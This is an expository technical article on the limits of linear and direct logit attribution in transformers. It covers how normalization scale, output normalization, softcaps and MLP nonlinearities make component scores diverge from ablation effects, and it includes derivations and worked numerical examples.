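# Limits of Linear Attribution in Transformers with Normalization and Nonlinear Layers

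## How a transformer's output is split into parts

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Linear attribution methods explain a logit by writing it as a sum, with one term for each part of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, use these sums to decide which parts to study more closely.

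A transformer's output can be written as an exact sum of terms, one for each part. Whether a term also predicts what would happen without its part depends on details of the architecture that most transformer diagrams leave out.

### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in the way these methods rely on. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding. Every later layer computes another vector of the same length and adds it to a running total. The running total at a given token position is called the residual stream. Layers take their input from this stream, which does no processing itself, and add their output to it. They can affect one another only through the stream.

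Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In a pre-norm transformer, the usual design, each layer works on a normalized copy of the stream and adds its result to the stream itself:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)).$$

Applying this rule from the bottom of the network to the top gives the final stream as a plain sum,

$$x = e + \sum_i a_i + \sum_l m_l,$$

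where $e$ is the embedding, $a_i$ the output of attention head $i$ and $m_l$ the output of the MLP in layer $l$. (Bias vectors, where a model has them, supply one more constant term.) No approximation enters, and the equation holds on every input.

An attention layer contains many heads, which are the only parts that move information between positions. For the token at position $p$, a head computes $W_O \sum_q A_{pq} W_V \hat{x}_q$, where $\hat{x}_q$ is the normalized stream at position $q$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices, and the weights $A_{pq}$ set how much the head takes from each position. These weights come from a softmax over comparisons between positions, so they also depend on the stream. Programmers usually stack the results of all heads and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and showed that this is equivalent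 to each head adding its own vector independently, so the sum can include a separate term for each head.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\hat{x} + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}},$$

where $\phi$ is a curved function, often one called GELU, that acts on each entry separately. Each entry is a neuron, and it adds its activation times its own column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. So the output of an MLP splits as cleanly as that of an attention layer. The input side is where the trouble lies. Because $\phi$ of a sum differs from the sum of the $\phi$s, there is no unique way to share a neuron's activation among the earlier components that fed it, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that they could not linearize through MLPs as they had through attention heads with their weights held fixed.

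The original 2017 transformer did not follow this plan. It used post-norm, which normalizes the stream after each addition, so every layer rescaled everything earlier layers had written. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training, and pre-norm became the most common choice. Some recent models also normalize a layer's output before adding it, one of the placements that *Peri-LN* (2025) compares. In these models the stream is still a sum, and its terms are the normalized outputs.

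### What folds out of normalization

Two kinds of normalization are in common use. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and mean $\mu$,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\lVert x-\mu\mathbf{1}\rVert^2/d+\epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2/d+\epsilon}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones, $\gamma$ is a learned gain that multiplies each entry separately ($\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication), $\beta$ is a learned bias, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. We call the denominator the scale and write it $s(x)$. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm as a substitute for LayerNorm that requires less computation. They hypothesized that LayerNorm's benefit comes mostly from rescaling rather than from subtracting the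 mean. Their networks performed about as well and ran 7% to 64% faster. When the mean of $x$ is zero, the two formulas agree apart from the bias.

LayerNorm looks like a serious obstacle to any linear account, but most of it goes away. Suppose a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ comes next, as it always does in these models. Subtracting the mean is itself a linear operation, multiplication by the fixed matrix $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/d$. Writing the whole thing out gives

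$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) + b = \frac{1}{s(x)}\,\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P\big)\,x + \big(W\beta + b\big).$$

The matrix $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P$ and the vector $W\beta+b$ are fixed after training, so an analyst can compute them in advance instead of treating centring, gain and bias as separate steps. TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, does this by default when it loads a model, using its *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module.

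Centring can also be folded into the weights that write to the stream. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, subtract the mean from each embedding, each output bias and each column of every output matrix. The stream then has mean zero at every layer, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing what the model computes. Attribution therefore poses the same problem in LayerNorm and RMSNorm models.

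That problem is the factor $1/s(x)$. Doubling $x$ would double the output of a linear map, but it leaves the normalized vector unchanged, apart from the negligible effect of $\epsilon$. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes this geometrically: the output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gain. Elhage and colleagues contrast this with batch normalization, an older technique that divides by a constant estimated during training. That constant can be folded completely into the weights, whereas LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute a new scale for every token of every prompt, and that scale depends on every component that has written to the stream.

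How much this matters in practice depends partly on the circuit's size. The documentation page *further comments*, which explains the folding procedure, says the scale can mostly be treated as a constant because it applies to the whole stream alike, but that a circuit that makes up a good fraction of the stream's length needs more care. The page gives no measurements to support this rule of thumb.

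### Direct logit attribution

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$. The logit of $v$ is the dot product of $w_v$ with the normalized stream.

Researchers more often study the difference between two logits. The standard example is indirect object identification, a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) made popular. The model is given a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The natural measure of success is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Taking the difference also cancels any amount that a component adds equally to all logits. Such an addition can give the component a high score for "Mary", but it doesn't change the probability of "Mary" because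 the softmax ignores it.

For tokens $A$ and $B$, define the readout direction by folding the gain and the centring into the difference of the two rows:

$$r = P\big(\gamma \odot (w_A - w_B)\big),$$

leaving out $P$ if the model uses RMSNorm. The logit difference is then $r^\top x / s(x)$, plus a constant from the biases. Now replace $x$ by the sum of component outputs, calling them $c_1, c_2, \dots$ whatever their type:

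$$\mathrm{logit}_A - \mathrm{logit}_B = \frac{r^\top x}{s(x)} + \text{const} = \sum_k \frac{r^\top c_k}{s(x)} + \text{const}.$$

The term $r^\top c_k/s(x)$ is the direct logit attribution (DLA) of component $k$. It is positive when the component's output points towards $A$ and negative when it points towards $B$. The same derivation works for a single logit, using $w_A$ alone.

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional stream, an embedding of $(2,1)$, one attention head that outputs $(7,-2)$ and one MLP that outputs $(-2,2)$. These add up to $(7,1)$, whose root mean square is $\sqrt{50/2}=5$. If the readout direction is $(1,-1)$, the projections are 1, 9 and −4, and dividing by 5 gives scores of 0.2, 1.8 and −0.8. The scores add up to 1.2, which matches the projection of the normalized stream, $(7-1)/5 = 1.2$.

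This split requires dividing all the components by the same number, the scale recorded on the original run. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), the annotated source code of the library's attribution functions, explains that the scale is a property of the entire stream at a position, so applying a new LayerNorm to each piece would be wrong. Each piece would come out at the same length regardless of how much it had contributed, and the total would no longer match the logit. With the scale frozen, normalization is linear and the contributions add up to the logit. A few models then transform the logit further, and the sum does not account for that step. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, left two Gemma-4 models out of a comparison of linear decompositions because these models pass their logits through a softcap, a curve that limits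 extreme values.

Direct logit attribution goes back to the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens applies the model's final readout to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. Direct logit attribution applies that readout separately to each vector that makes up the stream. It keeps the normalization scale fixed, whereas the logit lens recomputes it.

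### Why researchers use it

Linear attribution is appealing largely because it requires little computation. One run of the model gives the output of every component, and one dot product per component then gives its contribution. Testing the components by experiment takes another run for each one. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, has 36 layers of 32 heads, so testing every head on one prompt takes 1,152 more runs.

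Because the parts add up exactly to the output, their sum can be used to check the calculation. Gao and Gao (2026) used this check in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave base models a list of short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar" according to its class (animals or food, for example), and then a new sentence to label. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the model favours the correct label by a factor of about seven. For every prompt, they added up the direct contributions of all heads and MLPs and compared the total with the model's actual margin. The mean error was 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B, presumably from rounding, since the models ran in 16-bit arithmetic.

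The scores quickly showed where the answer enters the stream. With twelve labelled examples, the margin in Qwen averaged +0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers, 30 to 35, contributed +0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. When Gao and Gao switched the class, so that the other label became the right answer, the margin swung by −1.33 nats. Fourteen heads accounted for half of the direct swing, and 46 heads, about 4% of those in the model, accounted for 80%. No single head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 nats. In SmolLM3, eight heads accounted for half of the direct swing and 45 for 80%. A researcher looking for the heads that write the answer can therefore use the scores to narrow the search from more than a thousand heads to a few dozen before running any experiments.

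### Effects and interventions

In each experiment that the scores let a researcher postpone, the researcher changes a component's output and then measures the model's output again. The experiments differ in how much of the model responds to the change.

The total effect of a component is the change in the output when the experimenter alters that component and recomputes everything after it. Later heads may direct their attention elsewhere, later neurons may switch on or off, and the scale takes on a new value at every normalization along the way. The direct effect excludes most of this. Here the experimenter lets the model run to the end as usual, subtracts the component from the final stream only, and recomputes the last scale. Writing $f(x) = r^\top x/s(x)$ for the readout, the direct effect of component $k$, counted as the loss from removing it, is

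$$f(x) - f(x - c_k).$$

This resembles the DLA score $r^\top c_k/s(x)$ and would equal it if subtracting $c_k$ left the scale alone, which in general it does not.

The literature does not consistently distinguish direct logit attribution (DLA) from the direct effect. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, splits the logits into a head's own projection, labeled the "direct effect", and an indirect effect that runs through all later layers. The note omits normalization for simplicity, and without normalization DLA and the direct effect are the same. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* treats them as separate quantities and measures the gap between them. The attention-only models in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) have no normalization. Their logit is a plain projection of the embedding plus the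 head outputs, so a head's DLA score equals its direct effect.

Removing a component requires choosing a replacement for its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This is simple, but if a head always writes roughly the same vector, later layers may use that vector as a constant, and deleting it can put the stream in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes what is specific to the current prompt. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another prompt, drawn at random from a suitable set, so that later layers receive a value the component actually produces.

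The choice of replacement values can decide the result of an ablation. Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had identified suffice for the task by replacing the output of all other heads at the final position. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, none of the margin survived, and the identified heads did no better than a random set. They traced the failure to the replacement values, which lay 2.5 times further from the heads' own outputs than averages over the task's prompts did. When the replacements came from matching prompts, a slightly enlarged set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin, and random sets of about that size did much worse. The replacement also determines which direct score to compare with an ablation. Zero ablation removes $c_k$, whereas mean ablation removes only $c_k$ minus its average, and this difference can be small even when $c_k$ is large.

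Activation patching is a more targeted intervention. The experimenter prepares two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the names John and Mary being swapped. They record a component's activation on the first prompt, insert it into the run on the second, and let the rest of the model continue. If the answer moves towards that of the first prompt, the activation carried some of the difference between the prompts. Patching measures a total effect, using a replacement chosen to isolate a single piece of information. It requires one run per component, so researchers often use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once.

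### Adding up and predicting

A direct logit attribution (DLA) score is the amount a component contributed directly to a logit in one run. The scores add up to the logit by construction, however the model works inside. Intervening on a component produces a second run, which this sum does not constrain. The scores can therefore add up exactly even if each one incorrectly predicts the effect of intervening on its component.

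In the labelling task, the direct scores attributed −0.36 nats of the −1.33-nat swing to attention in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen. When Gao and Gao patched the outputs of the same layers from a prompt whose final sentence belonged to the other class, the margin moved by −1.10. These figures are compatible because direct scores credit only the last component to write each contribution. Heads in these layers collect the label, and later heads and MLPs read much of that information and write it towards the logits. Direct scores also omit work at earlier positions, since only the residual stream at the final position feeds the logit. For example, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence to the position of its label. The answer depends on that information, but what these heads write there receives no direct score.

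Errors in the opposite direction, where a part's score overstates the effect of ablating it, are the greater worry for anyone who uses DLA to pick out important parts. Before running one ablation, Gao and Gao predicted from the direct contributions that ablating the seven heads with the largest direct shares in the late layers would remove 0.3 to 0.5 nats of the +0.68 margin. It removed 0.16, with a 95% interval running from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24. They counted this as weak support for their account, which is fair because the interval includes both the predicted range and zero.

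## What theory says about normalization

A DLA score relies on the assumption that removing the component would not change the final scale. Removal generally does change the scale, and the resulting error can be calculated exactly with a few lines of algebra.

### The scale-change formula

Suppose an experimenter lets the model run to the end and then changes one component's output in the final stream from $c$ to $c'$. The stream goes from $x$ to $x' = x + c' - c$ and its scale from $S$ to $S'$. The old readout is $f = r^\top x/S$ and the new one is $r^\top x'/S'$. (Both leave out the constant from the biases, which normalization does not rescale.) Since $1/S'$ equals $(S/S')\cdot(1/S)$, the readout changes by

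$$\Delta f = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{r^\top x}{S} + \frac{r^\top (c'-c)}{S}\right) - \frac{r^\top x}{S} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right) f + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DLA},$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$ is the change in the component's score, still computed with the original scale. If the experimenter deletes the component outright, $\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$ is simply minus its score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived this formula to help explain why deleting an attention head often hurts a model's performance less than the head's DLA score suggests. They considered the last layer of a model that runs attention and the MLP in parallel. A head's output there goes straight to the final normalization, so the formula gives the head's total effect. For a component with more layers after it, the formula gives only the "direct effect", which is their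 term for the DLA score.

The $\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$ term is the change that the score predicts, multiplied by the ratio of the two scales. The other term, $(S/S'-1)f$, is a rescaling term. When the scale shrinks, normalization divides everything the other components wrote by a smaller number, so the existing readout grows in proportion. The rescaling term is proportional to the whole readout, which is often many times larger than any one component's score. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the ratio is 1.02 and two logits differ by 10, so rescaling alone changes the difference by 0.2. In many of the models they studied, a head's score above 1 is already significant, so a 2% change in scale can hide a fair part of what a head contributed.

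This rescaling affects raw logits more than logit differences. If tokens $A$ and $B$ have logits of 20 and 17, a ratio of 1.02 raises the first by 0.40 and the second by 0.34, but raises their difference by only 0.06. Most of each logit in this example is common to both tokens, and the rescaling term multiplies that common part too. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit from every logit before measuring anything, which removes the part common to the whole vocabulary. Rescaling can still affect logit differences, because a confident model can separate two tokens by 10 or more.

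Whether the scale rises or falls depends on how the component lies relative to the rest of the stream. For a deletion, with $x' = x - c$,

$$S^2 - S'^2 = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2 + 2\,c^\top x'}{d}.$$

Removing a component lowers the scale unless the component points strongly enough against the rest of the residual stream. Components that support the same answer tend to point in similar directions, which is Rushing and Nanda's explanation for why $S$ exceeded $S'$ on most of the tokens they examined. Substituting the component's output from another prompt restores some of the length, but the substitute is unlikely to align with the stream as the original did.

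The ratio depends heavily on how a component aligns with the rest of the stream. A component at right angles to the rest needs a fifth of the stream's length to produce a ratio of 1.02, while one that points the same way needs only 2%. The rule of thumb that the scale matters only for circuits that make up a good fraction of the stream's length therefore works for components at right angles, but can fail badly for aligned ones.

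### Two worked examples

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose normalization divides by the vector's length, which differs from the root mean square only by a constant factor. Let the stream be $a + b = (3,4)$, with $a = (3,0)$ and $b = (0,4)$, and let the readout direction be $(1,0)$. The stream's length is 5, so the readout is $3/5 = 0.6$.

With the scale frozen at 5, $a$ scores 0.6 and $b$ scores 0. Deleting $b$ leaves $(3,0)$, which has length 3, so the readout rises from 0.6 to 1. Thus $b$ was lowering the readout by 0.4 despite its score of 0. Deleting $a$ leaves $(0,4)$, whose readout is 0, a loss of 0.6 that equals $a$'s score.

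For a second example, let the stream be $(3,0) + (1,0)$. Its length is 4, its readout is 1, and the parts score 0.75 and 0.25. Despite these scores, deleting either part leaves the readout unchanged, because the remaining part normalizes to the same vector as the full stream.

| Stream | Part | Frozen-scale score | Gradient times part | Loss when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) + (0,4) | (3,0) | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
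| (3,0) + (0,4) | (0,4) | 0 | −0.384 | −0.4 |
| (3,0) + (1,0) | (3,0) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| (3,0) + (1,0) | (1,0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Rearranging the formula shows why one score out of four was right. For a deletion,

$$f(x) - f(x-c) = \mathrm{DLA} - \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\frac{r^\top (x-c)}{S}.$$

The error in the score equals the relative change in scale times the remaining components' contribution. Removing $a$ causes no error because the remaining contribution is zero, but removing $b$ leaves a contribution of 0.6, which the new scale increases by two thirds.

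*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) splits the effect of any change to the residual stream in the same way, into a direct term computed at the original scale and an indirect term caused by the new scale. The indirect term can be nonzero even if the change is orthogonal to the readout direction. It was small in the paper's experiments, but these deleted sentences from prompts, which still leaves the model ordinary text to process, unlike an ablation.

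The examples also give a test for the sign of an effect. If the readout is positive, deleting a component lowers it only when the component's share of the readout exceeds the fraction by which the deletion shrinks the scale. The vector $(1,0)$ supplied 25% of both the readout and the scale, so deleting it had no net effect. In Rushing and Nanda's case of a ratio of 1.02 and a difference of 10, deleting a component that scores about 0.2 leaves the difference unchanged, and deleting one that scores 0.1 slightly raises it, even though the score is positive.

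### The gradient of a normalized readout

Attribution patching and related methods use gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. For RMSNorm, or for LayerNorm after centring, and leaving out the tiny constant $\epsilon$, the gradient of the scale is $x/(d\,s)$, and $d\,s^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2$. The quotient rule then gives

$$\nabla f = \frac{r}{s} - \frac{r^\top x}{s^2}\,\nabla s = \frac{1}{s}\left(r - \frac{r^\top x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x\right).$$

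The gradient is the readout direction $r$ with its component along the stream $x$ removed, divided by $s$. Its inner product with $x$ is $x^\top \nabla f = (r^\top x - r^\top x)/s = 0$, so the gradient is orthogonal to the stream. This is because stretching the stream does not change the normalized vector, so the output has zero slope in that direction.

A common gradient score for a component is the dot product of its output with the gradient:

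$$c_k^\top \nabla f = \mathrm{DLA}_k - f\cdot\frac{c_k^\top x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction on the right is the component's share of the stream's squared length, and these shares add up to 1. The gradient score is therefore the DLA score minus an amount proportional to that share. In the first example, $b$ accounts for 16/25 of the squared length, so the amount subtracted from its score is $0.64 \times 0.6 = 0.384$. For $a$, the amount is $0.36 \times 0.6 = 0.216$, which lowers its score from 0.6 to 0.384.

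The gradient scores of all components sum to zero, whatever the output is. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this result that includes $\epsilon$. When relevance is passed back through LayerNorm by the gradient-times-input rule, only the fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$ of the total remains, which is almost zero in practice. They call this a relevance collapse and consider it a defect, because they require explanation scores to add up to the output. They fix it by treating the scale as a constant when computing the gradient, which takes one extra instruction in the code. This restores the sum for this step and turns the gradient score back into the DLA score.

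Whether the collapse is a defect depends on what the scores are meant to measure. Scores that show what makes up the logit must total $f$, whereas scores that measure its sensitivity to small changes must total zero, because enlarging all components together has no effect. A single list of scores can do both only if $f$ is zero, where the correction for length vanishes and the two sets of scores agree. Frozen-scale scores are therefore most reliable as measures of sensitivity when the model is undecided between the two tokens, and they diverge from the sensitivity scores as the model becomes more confident.

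Deleting a component is a large change, and neither set of scores predicts its effect in general. The gradient was close to the true effect for $b$ (−0.384 against −0.4) but far from it for $a$ (0.384 against 0.6). The frozen-scale score for $a$ happened to be exact.

### Neurons that work through the scale

Trained models contain neurons that behave much like the vector $b$. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies entropy neurons, a small group in the last MLP layer whose output vectors are unusually long but barely change any logit directly. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those dimensions.

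Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They did this over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the final scale free to change (the total effect) and once with it frozen (the direct effect). Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. It made a substantial difference for six entropy neurons, and for some of them only a small fraction of the effect remained. The frozen scale is evidently a good approximation for most single neurons in that layer but a very poor one for a few important ones.

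With $\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$ near zero, the formula reduces to the rescaling term, which multiplies all logits by about the same factor. This flattens or sharpens the probability distribution but mostly preserves the ranking of tokens. Stolfo and colleagues observed this pattern in models from five families, up to LLaMA2 7B. When the model can predict the next token by copying from earlier in a repeated passage, the neurons make the prediction less confident, which limits the loss if the copied token is wrong. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* also traced their effect on confidence to the LayerNorm scale. Because DLA gives these neurons scores near zero, a researcher who selects components by score would miss them.

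### Reporting the scale as a separate factor

An exact alternative to freezing the scale is to keep it as a factor of its own. Write $N(x) = r^\top x$ for the readout before division. Then for any two runs,

$$\frac{f(x_2)}{f(x_1)} = \frac{N(x_2)}{N(x_1)}\cdot\frac{s(x_1)}{s(x_2)}.$$

$N$ is a sum over components, so the usual split applies to it exactly. The second ratio comes only from normalization. In the first example, deleting $b$ leaves $N$ at 3, but the change in scale multiplies the readout by 5/3. In the second, deleting $(1,0)$ multiplies $N$ by 3/4 and the scale factor is 4/3, so the two cancel and the readout stays the same.

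Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, used this split to explain how a model adds up evidence. They trained 45 tiny transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens. One token in each group represents a cause with two possible values, and the other two represent effects that each match the cause with a fixed probability $p$. The correct log-odds for the cause are $\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ after one effect and $2\lambda$ after two effects that agree. But the only useful attention layer in each model roughly averaged the two tokens instead of adding them, so the part of the stream that represents the evidence did not increase in length after the second effect.

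Most of the missing amplification came from the final LayerNorm. Each token's vector also encodes which of the three variables it stands for. The three variable vectors sum to zero, so averaging two of them gives a vector half as long as one. The residual stream is therefore shorter after two effects than after one, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller scale and the same evidence produces larger log-odds.

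Mohammadpour and Franke also calculated ordinary additive scores for the same change, dividing each component by the scale of its own run. The attention layer got the largest share and the embedding the next largest. Both calculations are exact, but an additive split has to include any change of scale in the components' scores. The multiplicative version also passed an intervention test. When they added evidence to the stream after the attention layer, the log-odds moved further after two effects than after one, and the ratio of the two shifts was close to the measured scale factor.

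The scale can itself be split further. With every component centred,

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k \lVert c_k\rVert^2 + \frac{2}{d}\sum_{j<k} c_j^\top c_k + \epsilon,$$

so each pair of components lengthens or shortens the stream according to how well the two align. Mohammadpour and Franke used the expansion to examine a failure. In one set of tokens, training never showed the models how to predict the cause from both effects. The squared scale there fell by only 67% as much as in the other sets, and the log-odds came out below $2\lambda$. The components had about their usual lengths but aligned differently, and no single pair was to blame.

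Their models have five components and ten pairs. Qwen3-4B has 1,189 components, counting each head and each MLP layer as one, and about 700,000 pairs. At that size, the shares of squared length from the gradient formula are a more practical summary because they give one number per component. The ratio of readouts is also undefined when the first readout is zero and hard to interpret when the sign changes, which limits its use for logit differences that interventions are meant to reverse. Even so, a researcher can report $N$ and the scale side by side with almost no extra computation, since DLA already requires both.

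### Growing streams and early contributions

The stream tends to get longer from layer to layer. When a layer adds $u$ to the stream $x$, the squared length changes by $2x^\top u + \lVert u\rVert^2$, which is negative only if $u$ points far enough against $x$. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) observes that layer outputs tend to correlate positively with the stream, because each layer computes its output from the stream. Normalization also removes the stream's length from the layer's input, so the layer cannot adjust the size of its output to the stream's length at a particular token. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the length grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, nearly fivefold over that range.

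An early component's output stays in the residual stream at its original size while the stream grows. Each later layer divides the stream by the scale at that layer, so a vector written at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL is about a fifth as strong at layer 41 as it was in the layers just after layer 5. DLA uses only the final scale, so an early head can strongly influence the layers just after it and still get a very low score. But deleting a vector that makes up little of the final stream changes the final scale little, unless the vector is closely aligned with the rest of the stream.

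Growth can also dilute late layers. *SiameseNorm* (2026) points out that a late layer gets an input of standard size but has to update a much larger stream, so its relative contribution shrinks unless its outputs grow as well. Which layers lose more depends on how closely the growth of later outputs matches that of the stream. When *SiameseNorm* started with a longer stream by normalizing the embedding, which raised the embedding's length from about 2 to 45, growth in the early layers flattened out but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, got worse by 0.4.

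*LayerRoPE* (2026) divides the many attempts to contain the growth into two kinds. Some limit what each layer reads or writes. Others replace the single stream with several parallel streams or with a learned combination of earlier layers' outputs. For the second kind, an attribution has to include the weights the model uses to mix the streams or outputs.

Limiting the stream's length does not by itself undo the dilution. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the running sum of $n$ outputs by $\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the stream's length constant if the outputs are orthogonal and of equal size. But the division scales early and late outputs by the same factor, which the next normalization cancels, so each output still accounts for $1/n$ of the squared length. With 52 layers of two sublayers each, each sublayer accounts for about 1%, and deleting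 one would change the final scale by about half a percent. These figures are only a baseline, because real outputs differ in size and are not exactly orthogonal.

### Models that normalize in more places

The formulas so far assume that the model adds each component's output to the residual stream unchanged. This is true of Llama and Qwen3, but many current open models also normalize elsewhere.

| Model | Layer input | Layer output | Queries and keys |
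|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | yes | no | no |
| Qwen3 | yes | no | yes, per head |
| Gemma 3 | yes | yes | yes, per head |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | no | yes | yes, per layer |
| Beam | yes | yes | yes |

According to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026), the first Gemma normalized only layer inputs, while Gemma 2, 3 and 4 normalize outputs too. OLMo 2 moved the normalization from inputs to outputs. Its technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), found that this change, together with normalizing queries and keys, made training more stable.

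With output normalization, the heads in a layer first add their outputs into a vector $u = \sum_h u_h$, and the model writes $\gamma_o \odot u/s(u)$ to the stream, where $\gamma_o$ is the gain of the output normalization. The stream still splits exactly into whole-layer outputs. To split a layer's output among its heads, the analyst has to assign each head $\gamma_o \odot u_h/s(u)$, with $s(u)$ frozen at its recorded value. Otherwise the heads' scores would not add up to the layer's total. The same applies to the neurons of an MLP.

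Freezing $s(u)$ keeps the sum exact, but it adds a second frozen scale to every head's score. Deleting one head changes $s(u)$, and normalization then enlarges the contributions of all the other heads in the layer. For example, if two heads output $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$, deleting either one leaves the layer's normalized output unchanged. Later layers receive the same input, so the total effect is also zero. In a model like Llama, the same deletion would change the residual stream, and later components could respond to that change.

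Output normalization also limits the length of a layer's contribution. Reflection AI says it uses output normalization because this limit makes the size of the stream depend mostly on the learned output gains and much less on what happens inside each layer. Replacing a layer's whole output with its output on another prompt should therefore disturb the stream's scale less than it would without output normalization, although the new output may still align differently with the stream.

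Normalizing queries and keys has a narrower effect on attribution. Queries and keys determine how much a head takes from each position, and DLA uses those attention weights as the run produced them, so its scores need no correction. The normalization does matter to a researcher who wants to explain the attention weights themselves. In Llama, each query and key is a linear function of earlier components' outputs once the input scale is frozen. In Qwen3, which normalizes queries and keys, each has one more scale to freeze. Türkoğlu (2026) compared the two models' reference code in *The novelty exposed* and found that this normalization is essentially the only difference between their attention, with two lines added and two changed.

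*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) distinguishes two ways of normalizing queries and keys. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalize each head separately. OLMo 2 and 3 normalize the queries of all heads in a layer together, and do the same for the keys, so changing one head's query also rescales the other heads' queries. OLMo especially needs some normalization of this kind because its layers take the residual stream as input without normalizing it first, and large queries and keys can make training diverge.

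Gemma 2 and Beam also pass each final logit through a softcap, $30\tanh(o/30)$. Because this function is nonlinear, an amount that a component adds equally to two logits no longer cancels in their difference. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that, halfway between the two states its experiments compared, Gemma 2's raw logits had a median size of about 42, or 1.4 times the cap. At that size, a small change in a raw logit changes the capped logit by only about a fifth as much. A geometric prediction of the largest effect an intervention could have was off by a median of 28% in Gemma 2, compared with 2.1% to 5.6% in models without a cap. Removing the cap eliminated most of Gemma 2's excess error.

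## What theory says about MLPs and interactions between components

Normalization distorts attribution through a single number, the scale, which an analyst can freeze or report separately. The same approach does not work for an MLP, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a sum of contributions from earlier components. The effect of one contribution therefore depends on the sum of the others.

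### The interaction term

Consider one neuron and two earlier components. With the scale at the MLP's input frozen, the components add $x$ and $y$ to the neuron's input, and the neuron's activation is $f(x+y)$, where $f$ includes any bias. The interaction term is

$$I = f(x+y) - f(x) - f(y) + f(0).$$

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) uses the same expression for the features of any model and describes it as a discrete version of a second derivative. The expression is zero when the effect of adding one component doesn't depend on whether the other is present. This is always true if $f$ is a straight line, and each component's share is then its contribution times the slope.

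When $I$ is not zero, rearranging the definition shows where the ambiguity comes from:

$$f(x+y) - f(y) = \big[f(x) - f(0)\big] + I.$$

The left side is the loss from removing the first component, and the bracket is the gain from adding it alone. They differ by the interaction $I$, which neither component produces by itself. The sum of the two removal losses therefore includes $I$ twice, while the sum of the gains from adding each component alone omits it. Two scores that add up to $f(x+y)-f(0)$ must divide $I$ between the components, but the values of $f$ don't determine how.

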